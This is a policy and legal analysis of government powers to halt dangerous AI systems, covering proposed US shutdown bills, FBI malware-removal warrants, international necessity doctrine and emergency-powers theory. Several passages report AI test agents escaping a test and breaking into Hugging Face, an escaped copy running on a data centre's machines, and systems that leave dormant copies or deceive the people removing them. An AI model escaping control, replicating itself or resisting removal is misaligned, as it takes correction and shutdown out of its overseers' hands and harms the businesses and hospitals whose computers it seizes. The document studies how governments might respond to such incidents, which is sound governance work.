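| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, in some cases without any harm | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Near-term risk on the same scale |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
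| Proof required | The Secretary's determination | Preliminary determination, then a written finding for a final order | Enough to persuade the judge |
| Measures | Restricting access, stopping inference, full shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Blocking release or use |
| Duration | No limit | Provisional order 45 days; final order 90 days, renewable | Baker Botts gives no limit |
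| Review | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | Hearing; district court after a final order | Judge decides before the halt |
| Duties to users | Notice as far as practicable | None in section 8 | Baker Botts mentions none |
| Compensation | None | None in section 8 | Baker Botts mentions none |

### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face incident?

The wording of the Kill Switch Act fits the Hugging Face incident badly, although its sponsors presented it as a response to that incident. The copy on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably wrote it without knowing about the case.

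The biggest difficulty is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a "controlled environment". Homeland Security could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of a test.

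OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as one type of structured testing, so "other structured testing" must include tests that don't meet that definition, and a badly controlled test could be one. A judge might still reject this reading because it would reward a developer for careless testing. The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

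The bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, which causes a further problem. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. If the test applies to each model separately, OpenAI was not a covered company for that model. If it applies to the company's large models together, OpenAI was covered because it sold other models. The revenue test is ambiguous in the same way.

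It is also debatable whether the agents pursued an unintended goal, because OpenAI wanted them to solve the test and they broke into Hugging Face to do so. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". This defence seems weaker than the one based on testing, because the bill lists changing safety restrictions and subverting monitoring as examples of loss of control, whatever the system's final aim.

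The Secretary could probably have issued an order in July and defended it in court, but with a substantial risk of losing. OpenAI would have had little reason to challenge the order because it was already shutting the model down. The exclusion could weaken the reporting duty more than the power to issue orders. If an escape during a test is not a covered incident, the bill would not require a developer that discovers one to tell anybody.

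The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for tests, and it covers unreleased models. The agents' conduct also fits its description, since they carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control. But the Act also requires a real risk of more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the known harm was far smaller. The Commerce Secretary could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face so quickly might have attacked a hospital or a bank next. That might support a provisional order, which no court could have reviewed at the time, but a final order would need better evidence.

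The act's reporting duty fits the incident more easily. "Loss of control" of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if no harm follows. The act's only exception for tests is where a model deceives its developer during an evaluation meant to provoke deception.

Anthropic's draft would have been harder to use because the Commerce Department would have needed to convince a judge of a near-term risk on the same enormous scale. The break-in had ended more than a week before the public learned whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI was already stopping its tests, so a judge could easily have seen no need for an order. The Senate's power over releases would probably have been irrelevant, because the agents escaped from an internal test.

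### Could customers challenge an order or claim compensation?

Customers get very little from any of these proposals. The Kill Switch Act gives only the company that receives the order the right to petition the Secretary or go to the D.C. Circuit. A customer could try an ordinary lawsuit against the department, as Legion LegalTech did after the Fable 5 order, but the government would argue that Congress had created a special route for the company and meant to exclude everyone else.

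The customer would also struggle to get evidence. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws, including state laws, would not cover non-public information that companies submit to the department. Trade secrets and security flaws are good reasons for some secrecy, but the exemption could hide the facts a customer needs to show that the shutdown was unnecessary or lasted too long.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer gets a hearing. The Act does not specify who may challenge a final order in court, so a customer with a serious loss might be able to sue in the Washington district court. Neither customers nor the developer could challenge a provisional order in court. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but need not publish provisional ones, so a business could lose a service for weeks without seeing the government's reasons.

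Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act's emergency section provides money for bystanders. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the Kill Switch Act also does not protect companies from lawsuits for obeying an order. Customers could therefore try to sue the AI company for breach of contract. The company would probably argue that it had to obey the government, and many service contracts excuse a supplier in that situation.

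The Kill Switch Act might still reduce customers' losses. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It must also consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one dangerous capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An older model was a useful fallback for Fable 5's customers in June. But the department doesn't have to adopt these measures, so it could decide not to require companies to prepare a backup.

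### Could officials order the data-centre operator to cut the power?

In the data-centre case, the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary give orders to the escaped system's developer, if the developer met the size tests. The developer could stop its own service, but that would not affect the escaped copy. The building's operator owns the machines the copy runs on, but it is not a covered company under the bill because it does not offer the system to customers or earn revenue from it.

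The result would be similar if the operator were a large cloud company that sold its own AI models. It would count as a covered company, but the shutdown duties concern "a covered technology of such covered entity", which most naturally means the company's own models. The Secretary might try to extend the definition to data-centre operators through the yearly update, but would have to do so before the emergency, and a court might find that the rule went beyond an update.

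The FRONTIER Act comes closer. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended use. A cloud company that knowingly runs the model under a contract with the developer would have to stop. But an operator whose machines have been taken over by an escaped copy is not acting in concert with the developer, since the developer presumably also wants the copy removed.

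The act's trigger is also broader than its remedy. A model that evades its developer's control can create a catastrophic risk, but the order suspends only the developer's development, deployment or internal use of the model. An escaped copy running without anyone's permission arguably falls outside all three. Section 8 extends an order to modified versions of the model, which would help if the copy had altered itself, but not to other machine owners.

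Anthropic's draft seems no better suited to the case, since it concerns the release or use of a developer's model. It might even stop Homeland Security from acting against the escaped copy under another law, if a court read its ban on suspensions by other federal agencies broadly. This is less likely under the FRONTIER Act, because its exclusive procedure covers only restrictions on what a developer does. The president could still try to use the Defense Production Act or, in wartime, section 706 against the operator, but the legal doubts about those powers would remain.

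California's recommendations refer to companies shutting down "their models", so the new power might not apply to the operator either. The governor might not need it, because the state's existing emergency law already gives a fairly strong basis for ordering the electricity cut off.

The failed British amendment NC12 named data centres as well as AI systems. A similar clause in an American bill would let officials order whoever controls the machines to isolate or switch them off. Such an order would also directly affect the 1,000 businesses and the hospital, and none of the American drafts has a procedure for weighing their losses before it is issued.

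## What may a government do once a system runs on other people's computers?

Officials who want to stop a copy of an AI system that its developer cannot reach have to deal with whoever controls the machine, its electricity or its internet connection. If that person agrees to help, the officials may need no special power. If not, the best-tested tool in the United States is a search warrant, which the FBI has used several times to delete malicious software from privately owned computers. These warrants work well for removing a known program from a known machine, but they give much weaker legal support for switching off machines that innocent people are using.

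### Who can stop the copy?

Cloud companies often rent out virtual servers, which are parts of a physical machine that each behave like a separate computer. The company can stop one virtual server and leave the rest running. Cloud contracts commonly let the company suspend an account that endangers others, so it may be able to act without an order.

If it refuses, investigators can ask a judge for a warrant. In March 2026, US investigators executed seizure warrants against virtual servers and internet domains used by four botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, according to Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*. The four botnets had taken over more than three million devices. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services,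 Google and DigitalOcean among the companies that assisted the investigation.

A data-centre landlord has less control, because its tenants own the computers and it supplies only the space, power and cooling. It cannot log in to a tenant's machine, but it can cut the machine's power. A warrant can cover the machine, and the All Writs Act of 1789 lets a federal court order a third party to help carry out the warrant. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record dialled numbers, partly because the work would not disrupt the company's business. A landlord ordered to cut power to a whole building could object that doing so would disrupt its business.

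An internet provider can block traffic to and from a machine. Lumen, a network operator, told The Hacker News that it had "null-routed" traffic linked to the botnets, meaning its routers discarded it. Blocking can keep a copy from spreading or receiving instructions over that connection, but the copy keeps running. Forcing an unwilling provider to block traffic is harder, because section 706 lets the president close wire networks only in war or under threat of war.

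The owner of an infected machine can clean it or let officials do so, but many owners don't know their machine is infected, and some lack the skill to fix it. The FBI's botnet warrants deal with this problem.

### Rule 41 and its 2016 amendment

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, normally lets a magistrate judge authorise searches only within the judge's own district. In 2013, a magistrate refused to let the FBI hack a computer whose location it did not know, partly because of this limit. The Justice Department proposed an amendment five months later (Lerner 2016, *A Warrant to Hack*). The Supreme Court sent the final text to Congress in April 2016 (Congressional Research Service, *Digital Searches and Seizures*), and the amendment took effect that December.

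The amended rule lets a judge in any district connected with the crime authorise remote searches outside that district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is. The second is when investigators are working under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), the part of the main anti-hacking statute that deals with damage to computers, and the damaged machines are in at least five districts. One warrant can then cover hundreds of machines across the country. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant.

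The *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* allow agents to "seize or copy" information in this way, but do not mention deleting it. The FBI treats deletion as part of the seizure. Magistrates have accepted this after hearing only the government's side, because the applications were kept secret from the owners. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the FBI is right.

### The Exchange servers, 2021

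In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into Exchange servers, which many organisations use to run their own e-mail. They installed web shells, small programs that let them get back in later. Microsoft announced the attack on 2 March, and the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published advice on 10 March. Owners removed web shells from thousands of machines, but hundreds remained at the end of the month.

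The FBI then applied to a federal judge in Texas for a warrant. In an affidavit, which the court later unsealed with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an agent argued that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the web shells themselves. The FBI had the passwords and planned to log in through each web shell, copy it as evidence and send a command that made the server delete it. The warrant gave agents 14 days, starting around 9 April. It did not let them copy anything else or change how the servers worked.

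By 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft's announcement, the FBI had removed web shells from hundreds of servers, according to the Justice Department. The FBI had tested the removal command on one of its own servers, found no effect on other files, and briefed an outside expert. The department reported no damage to the victims' machines, but nobody seems to have published an independent check. The FBI did not fix the flaws that had let the hackers in or look for other hacking tools, so a server could still be unsafe afterward.

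The FBI had asked for permission to delay notice for up to 30 days so that the hackers would not find out first. The department announced the operation on 13 April anyway. The FBI e-mailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to tell the others.

### PlugX, 2024 to 2025

The PlugX operation took much longer and depended on foreign police. PlugX is malicious software that lets hackers read, copy and delete files on Windows computers. The version in this case spread through USB sticks and received commands from a single server. The French security company Sekoia discovered the server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News.

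PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant explains how the bureau used it. When an infected computer contacted the server, the police could ask for its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They would send the delete command only if the address was in the United States. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect the owners' files.

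A federal judge in Pennsylvania issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, about eleven months after Sekoia's discovery. The FBI renewed the warrant repeatedly because a computer could receive the command only when it contacted the server. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Some machines probably stayed infected, since an agent had told the court in December that many still were.

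The FBI asked to delay notifying owners until 11 January 2025, so someone whose computer it had cleaned in August might have waited more than four months to find out. The notice then went through internet providers, which had to work out which customer had used each IP address.

Later operations have gone further than deleting a file. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had changed the settings of home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes the most recent case, in which the FBI and its partners removed malware from over 100 servers. The announcement came in November 2026, about eight years after that malware began infecting computers.

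### Would this work against an AI system?

The method fits well if an AI system has left small programs on many computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The owners are innocent, and the programs can be identified and deleted without stopping the machines. "Damage" is also easy to show, because the statute defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. An AI system would probably cause such an impairment by installing itself without permission.

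Speed is a more serious problem. The FBI took six weeks in one case and eleven months in the other, while OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. But judges caused little of the delay. In 2021, the government spent most of the time urging owners to act, and in the PlugX case it had to wait until French police controlled the server. A magistrate can take an agent's oath by telephone, as one did in the PlugX case. Officers may also search without a warrant if lives are in danger and there is no time to get one.

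Finding the machines and testing the command usually takes longer than getting a judge's signature. Even if Congress shortened the legal steps to an hour, the FBI would still need to know where the system was. Skipping the tests would save time, but a faulty command could wipe the owners' data.

To get the warrant, agents must also show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that they will find evidence of a crime. They do not have to name a suspect, but the offence in both cases applies to "whoever" knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage. An AI system is not a legal person, so a human or a company must be behind the act. A thief who stole a model's weights and released the model onto other people's computers would easily qualify. A developer that accidentally lost control of its model probably intended no damage, and the other versions of the offence still require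 somebody to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission.

In the first hours, nobody may know whether a theft or an accident caused the incident, and a judge could reasonably issue a warrant to find out. The grounds for a warrant weaken as evidence of an accident builds up, so a developer that immediately gave the FBI a full and convincing account of its mistake could make the warrant harder to get. Congress could solve this by allowing warrants based on the danger alone. Fire and health inspectors can already get administrative warrants without suspicion of a crime.

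Stopping an escaped AI model could also do more harm to computer owners than the FBI's operations did. The FBI could clean an e-mail server or a home computer without taking it out of service. An escaped model may be sharing machines with other people's programs, and the safest way to stop it may be to turn those machines off. Both of the warrants described above ruled out seizing physical property, and a judge's approval to delete one file does not extend to shutting down a hospital's records system.

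The FBI also relied on the hackers' own passwords for the web shells and on the delete command built into PlugX. An escaped AI system may have no such command, and a capable one could change its passwords once it detected the first removals.

Copies may also come back. A computer that the FBI has cleaned of PlugX can catch it again from an infected USB stick. An adversarial AI system could be harder to remove because it might leave dormant copies and, as Gruetzemacher adds, try to deceive or persuade the people removing it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Repeated warrants, as in the PlugX case, can help, but only against copies that somebody can find.

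### Copies in other countries

An American warrant has no legal force abroad. The FBI limited both operations to computers in the United States, and other governments dealt with PlugX on their own territory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*, Sekoia's technique was used in ten countries under an agreed legal framework. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 IP addresses.

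The host country's consent is the easiest legal basis for action abroad. That country can use its own powers or invite foreign officials to help. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* reports that in March 2026 police took down SocksEscort, a criminal network of hijacked routers, and seized 23 servers in seven countries. Such operations usually take long preparation and work best between governments that trust each other.

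Without that trust, officials have to make a formal request for mutual legal assistance, which often takes months. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 speeds up some requests. Its members keep contact points open around the clock, and police may read data stored in another member state if a person with authority over the data consents. That permission does not cover deleting a program or switching off a server. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the convention.

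A government might act without consent, but governments disagree about whether secretly entering a computer abroad is illegal in itself. France treats unauthorised access to French systems as a possible violation of its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has doubted that international law contains a separate rule against such access. Destroying equipment or shutting down a foreign data centre would be much harder to defend. Gruetzemacher accepts that dealing with a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty.

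The government's best defence would be necessity. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, excuses an otherwise unlawful act under strict conditions. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. The conditions are:

1. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
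2. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the country it affects or of the international community as a whole.
3. The state must not have contributed to the situation, and the obligation it breaks must not itself rule out the defence.

Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's environmental justification for abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. It found that the danger was uncertain and not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

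Suppose a second copy of the escaped system is running in a foreign data centre and is about to attack American hospitals. The danger would be grave and imminent. But a remote shutdown would not be the only way to stop the attack if the host government could cut the power in time, even if asking would be inconvenient. The shutdown might also fail the second condition if hospitals in that country relied on the same data centre. The United States could also lose the defence through its own conduct, for instance if an American agency ran the test from which the system escaped. A private developer's carelessness would not normally count as the government's contribution.

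Even if a plea of necessity succeeded, the United States might still have to compensate for material loss, because Article 27 leaves that question open. The original obligation would also apply again once the emergency was over. The article does not specify the amount of compensation or the recipient. A foreign shop that lost two days' income could not sue under the article and would depend on its own government to press a claim.

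### Is there a way to stop every copy at once?

If copies of the system had spread to many countries, a government might look for a measure that works everywhere. A preliminary RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three that the United States could in theory try alone and at short notice. The study considers only catastrophic threats.

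The first would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would still shield many of the computers inside them, perhaps especially those in data centres. The pulse could also cause massive damage to the electricity grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and strike back.

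The second option is to shut down the internet. More than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables connect its networks, and many of the companies whose help the United States would need are abroad. Vermeer finds it more feasible to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI system, and it would disrupt payments, public safety and the search for its copies.

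The third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the system or use up the computing power it needs. No proven versions exist, and the programs could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable or effective. Where officials know their targets, Vermeer suggests, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably do less damage, but the study does not assess this in detail.

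### Who gets which order in the data-centre case?

The escaped system is in one building, so agents would not need the Rule 41 provision for computers in five or more districts. A magistrate judge in the local district could issue an ordinary warrant.

| Recipient | Order or request | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop its own service and help identify the copy | Its agreement | Does not stop the copy |
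| Operator | Isolate the machines that the system is using | Its agreement, or a warrant with an All Writs order | Nobody can identify them quickly |
| Operator | Cut power to the whole building | Governor's emergency order | Federal authority is doubtful |
| Internet providers | Disconnect the building | Their agreement, or section 706 in wartime | The copy keeps running and tenants go offline |
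| Tenants | Check their own machines and backups | Their agreement | Many lack the skill |
| Host of a copy abroad | Stop that copy | The host country's law | The United States cannot compel it |

Officials should start with the second row if they can. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what agents may search and seize. The PlugX warrant met this requirement without listing machines, by covering every American computer that contacted the hackers' server. If the escaped system's network traffic had a recognisable pattern, a warrant could similarly cover the machines that showed it. The operator could then isolate only a few machines, which would prevent most of the $20 million loss.

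In the data-centre case, however, nobody can find the right machines quickly. A judge might let agents search widely for the copy, but a blackout would turn off the computers of 1,000 businesses and a hospital, and most or all of those computers contain no evidence of a crime. That is hard to describe as a search or a seizure of evidence, and the All Writs Act cannot extend the warrant to cover it. The emergency exception lets agents act without a warrant when lives are at risk, but a court could still find the shutdown unreasonable, especially if it endangered the hospital's patients. Federal officials would therefore probably have to persuade the operator or ask the governor to issue the order.

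The legal problems would continue after the 48 hours. The system may have copied itself into tenants' files, and a business that restored an infected backup could start it again. Agents could ask for warrants to search particular backups, but they would need evidence about each one. No federal law clearly requires the tenants to check their data, or lets officials keep the power off until all 1,001 of them have done so.

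## Is it better to fix powers in advance or to improvise?

A government that has a law ready can act sooner when an AI system becomes dangerous, but its officials may use the law against harmless ones. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this trade-off since the seventeenth century, and a few economists have tried to measure it. There is little evidence, but most of it supports a compromise in which the law settles in advance who may act and who checks the decision, while officials keep a wide choice of measures.

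### Locke and the burning house

John Locke gave the classic defence of improvising in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that a legislature is too large and slow to handle emergencies, and that lawmakers cannot foresee everything. The executive therefore needs prerogative, a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. Locke's example was a fire in which officials may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop the flames from spreading, even if the law makes no exception. The tenants in the data-centre case are in that man's position.

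It is hard to judge whether a ruler acted for the public good, and Locke left that judgment to the people. If a ruler abuses the power and no judge on earth can hear their complaint, the people may "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance. Resistance would not compensate a shop that has lost $15,000. Locke also noticed that good rulers can be dangerous, because people let them stretch the law and a worse ruler later claims the same freedom.

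### Ackerman's expiring powers

The best-known modern case for writing the powers down is Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Ackerman, a Yale law professor, was writing about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He feared a cycle in which frightened politicians pass repressive laws after an attack, the laws fail to prevent the next one, and the politicians pass harsher laws. He also thought a democratic government had to act or it would lose public support. So he wanted the law to allow strong measures for a short time and to make permanent ones very hard to adopt.

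In The American Prospect, Ackerman proposed letting the president declare an emergency alone for a week or two while Congress considered it. A majority of both houses could then extend it for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about six and a half months, a small minority could therefore end any emergency by voting against an extension. Ackerman said he was not committed to the exact numbers.

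A rule like this would have mattered in June 2026, because the export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days and the administration would have needed a vote in Congress to keep it going. The rule would make no difference to a 48-hour power cut, which would end before Congress voted.

The same law journal published two replies that year. In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004) objected to the preventive detention that Ackerman's scheme would permit, arguing that locking up innocent people is wrong even if they are released after a few weeks. The objection applies to AI emergencies too, because a 48-hour limit does not protect a hospital patient who dies in the third hour. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge called Ackerman's proposal brave but classed it with earlier attempts to do the impossible through elaborate doctrine.

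Neither reply much weakens the case for expiry dates themselves. Cole is concerned with which measures the law should never allow, and a statute can include both a time limit and a list of forbidden measures. Ackerman himself wanted many extreme measures to remain forbidden. His design also includes compensation payments, which most writers on emergency powers leave out.

### Breaking the law openly

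*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) proposed instead that an official who faces a grave danger and has no lawful way to stop it should break the law, admit it openly and ask the public for approval afterwards. Oren Gross, another law professor, was worried that emergency powers spread into ordinary law. Officials and the public get used to them, agencies set up for a crisis outlive it, and judges rely on precedents set when people were afraid. Under his proposal, approval could come as a pardon, a jury's refusal to convict, or a statute that protects the official from lawsuits. If the public refuses, the official takes the punishment.

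The uncertainty is deliberate. As Gross explains, officials who cannot know whether the public will forgive them have a reason to break the law only when necessary. The law does not change, so the next official cannot point to a new power.

In the June order, the commerce secretary did the opposite of what Gross recommends. He relied on export law instead of admitting that Congress had written no law for a shutdown, and his department can interpret export law the same way again. If he had openly admitted the gap, Congress would have had a clear question to answer.

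Gross limited his argument to violent crises such as wars and terrorist attacks and left out economic crises and natural disasters. An AI system that attacks hospitals is close enough to a violent crisis for his reasoning to apply. But he did not have to consider the practical problem of getting a private company to cooperate. A president can at least expect soldiers to obey an illegal order, whereas an official who wants to stop an AI model usually needs the company's engineers, and its lawyers will ask for a lawful order. If the official admits the order is unlawful, the company has a strong reason to refuse, since its customers could sue it for obeying. Public approval weeks later would come too late to affect that decision.

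### Trusting the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that the executive has better information and can act faster, and that judges have no special talent for balancing security against liberty. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that laws such as the National Emergencies Act have hardly restrained presidents, and that elections and public opinion restrain them more. The act's history gives them some support, since presidents have kept one emergency in force for more than two decades.

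Their argument about speed is strong for AI, but their argument about information is much weaker because the developer usually knows more than the government does. In July 2026, the president's technology adviser received his briefing about OpenAI's agents ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. The public evidence suggests that officials overrated the danger in June, though they may have had secret evidence that justified the order. Judges have less reason to defer to officials who know less than the company they are regulating.

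Public opinion also protects bystanders poorly. A thousand small businesses in one building can lose $15 million between them without affecting an election, and most voters will be grateful that the danger has passed.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. A rule fixes what the law requires in advance, like a 55 mph speed limit. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards what the law required. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to study the subject first, while standards cost more to apply because everybody has to work out what they mean in each case. Rules are therefore better suited to situations that come up often, and standards to those that are rare and differ from one another.

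This seems to favour standards for AI emergencies, because there have been few of them and the next one may be very different from the last. If Congress had written a rule about large training runs in 2023, it would not have covered agents that escaped from a test. But in an emergency, officials and lawyers spend hours arguing about how to apply a standard. If each of those hours costs tens of millions of dollars, a detailed rule can be worth writing even for something that happens once in ten years.

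Officials also face some of the same questions in every emergency, including whom to call, who can sign an order and how the recipient can tell that it is genuine. These questions arise in false alarms and exercises too, so they come up more often than real emergencies do. Kaplow's reasoning supports firm rules for answering them and a looser standard for choosing what to shut down.

### Do emergency constitutions save lives?

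The most direct evidence comes from *Emergencies* (2022), in which the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examine whether emergency provisions in constitutions help governments cope with disasters. About nine in ten of the world's constitutions contain such provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution by how much it favours the executive in an emergency. A constitution scores high if, for example, the government can declare an emergency without parliament's approval and may then censor the press or expropriate property. They compared these scores with deaths from natural disasters in more than 100 countries over about two decades, controlling for the severity of each disaster.

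They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, although they had expected strong powers to save lives. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. They also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

The result is a reason to be wary of generous emergency powers, but it does not settle what a legislature should do about AI. Countries did not adopt their constitutions at random, and one with a history of strongmen may have both a powerful executive and badly built houses. Controlling for earthquake strength does not fully remove that problem. The scores also measure constitutional texts, while the American and British proposals on AI are ordinary statutes. Finally, a government can send boats and doctors to a flood without special powers,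 but an unwilling data-centre operator will not switch off its machines unless somebody can compel it.

The finding about ease of declaration is more useful because it suggests that lawmakers should worry about the trigger and the approval procedure at least as much as the list of measures.

### AIG, Lehman and the bank resolution laws

American officials improvised during the financial crisis of 2008. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG and took a stake of almost 80 per cent in return. It relied on an old power to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Officials later said that the same power could not have saved Lehman because it did not have enough good assets to secure a loan. The economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman did have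 the assets and that the real reasons for letting it fail were political.

If the officials were right, a gap in the law helped cause a disaster. If Ball is right, they had the power and chose not to use it, and the vague law gave them an excuse. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on an untested general emergency power.

A former AIG shareholder also sued over the company's rescue, and in 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take shares in the company. He awarded no damages, because without the rescue AIG would probably have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling on the shares because the shareholder had no right to bring that claim, so nine years after the rescue the courts had still not settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

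Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets a federal agency take over and wind down a large financial company. The Treasury secretary can start a takeover only if two-thirds of each of two agencies' boards recommend it. For most companies, those agencies are the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. If the company objects, a federal court in Washington has 24 hours to examine a few narrow questions, and the takeover goes ahead if the court has not decided by then. Large companies must also write plans for their own failure, known as living wills.

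This is the best existing model for an AI shutdown law, because Congress gave a judge a role but limited the delay to one day. An AI statute could set a shorter deadline. But there is little evidence that the model works under pressure. More than a decade after the act passed, regulators had not used this takeover power. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse was about to fail in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had resolution powers and a plan for using them. The government instead issued an emergency ordinance and pushed through a sale to the rival bank UBS. A law written in advance gives officials an option, but they may still prefer to improvise if they fear the consequences of their own plan.

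### Governors after COVID-19

American states went through the same process in reverse. Governors used broad emergency laws in 2020, and courts, voters and legislators then cut the laws back. Besides the changes in Michigan and Pennsylvania, the Cato Institute mentions new limits in Kentucky, where the legislature restricted many emergency orders to 30 days unless it approved an extension, and in Ohio, where legislators capped emergency declarations at 90 days.

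In the Cato article, Kevin Frazier concludes that reforms made after the powers have been used are reactive and needlessly partisan. He is right that they were reactive, but partisanship is only part of the explanation, since Ohio's Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto. It is also unclear whether the limits improved anything. Most took effect when vaccines were arriving and governors were already lifting restrictions, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the pandemic ending.

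The episode does show how hard it is to correct a vague law during a crisis. Michigan's governor issued orders for about half a year before the state's highest court struck down the 1945 statute they were based on.

### Clear rules or a smaller power?

The summer's incidents have made the argument for an AI shutdown law more urgent. An August article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website points out that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. A week earlier, lawyers writing in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) had dismissed such a law as science fiction, preferring rigorous testing, secure design and more resilient infrastructure. These measures are sensible and reduce the number of emergencies, but they don't settle what to do when one happens.

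Maldonado makes the best economic case for clear rules in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, which is about the June order. She argues that customers who have seen a model disappear overnight will split their work between suppliers or hesitate to use the most capable American models for anything important. Foreign buyers may turn to Chinese models whose weights are public, because Washington cannot switch those off. Developers may also tell the government less about their models' weaknesses if disclosing them leads to a shutdown.

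She wants written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines and an appeal. The government would first disclose the flaw confidentially and give the company a set period to repair it, as security researchers already do with ordinary software. If that failed, officials could restrict the dangerous function or limit access to vetted users. They would also have to show that attackers could not get the same capability from a foreign or open-weight model.

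Notice and a repair period take time, and there may be none once a system has escaped. Maldonado partly accepts this, since she makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Her procedure suits a flaw in a product on sale, but not agents that are already breaking into computers. The test about rival models makes no sense for such agents, because the victim is harmed just as much even if another model could have done the same damage. A shutdown law probably needs separate procedures for the two situations. Even with clear rules, customers would still lose service, though they might know sooner when it would return.

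Frazier is more afraid of abuse than of uncertainty. His Cato article asks for four limits on governors' emergency powers over AI:

1. An objective trigger, perhaps a finding by technical experts who are independent of the company involved.
2. Approval by the legislature within a short period, such as 14 days, or the declaration lapses.
3. A fixed expiry date, with new evidence and a new vote for each renewal.
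4. A list of the powers that governors may use in an AI incident, without the most sweeping ones.

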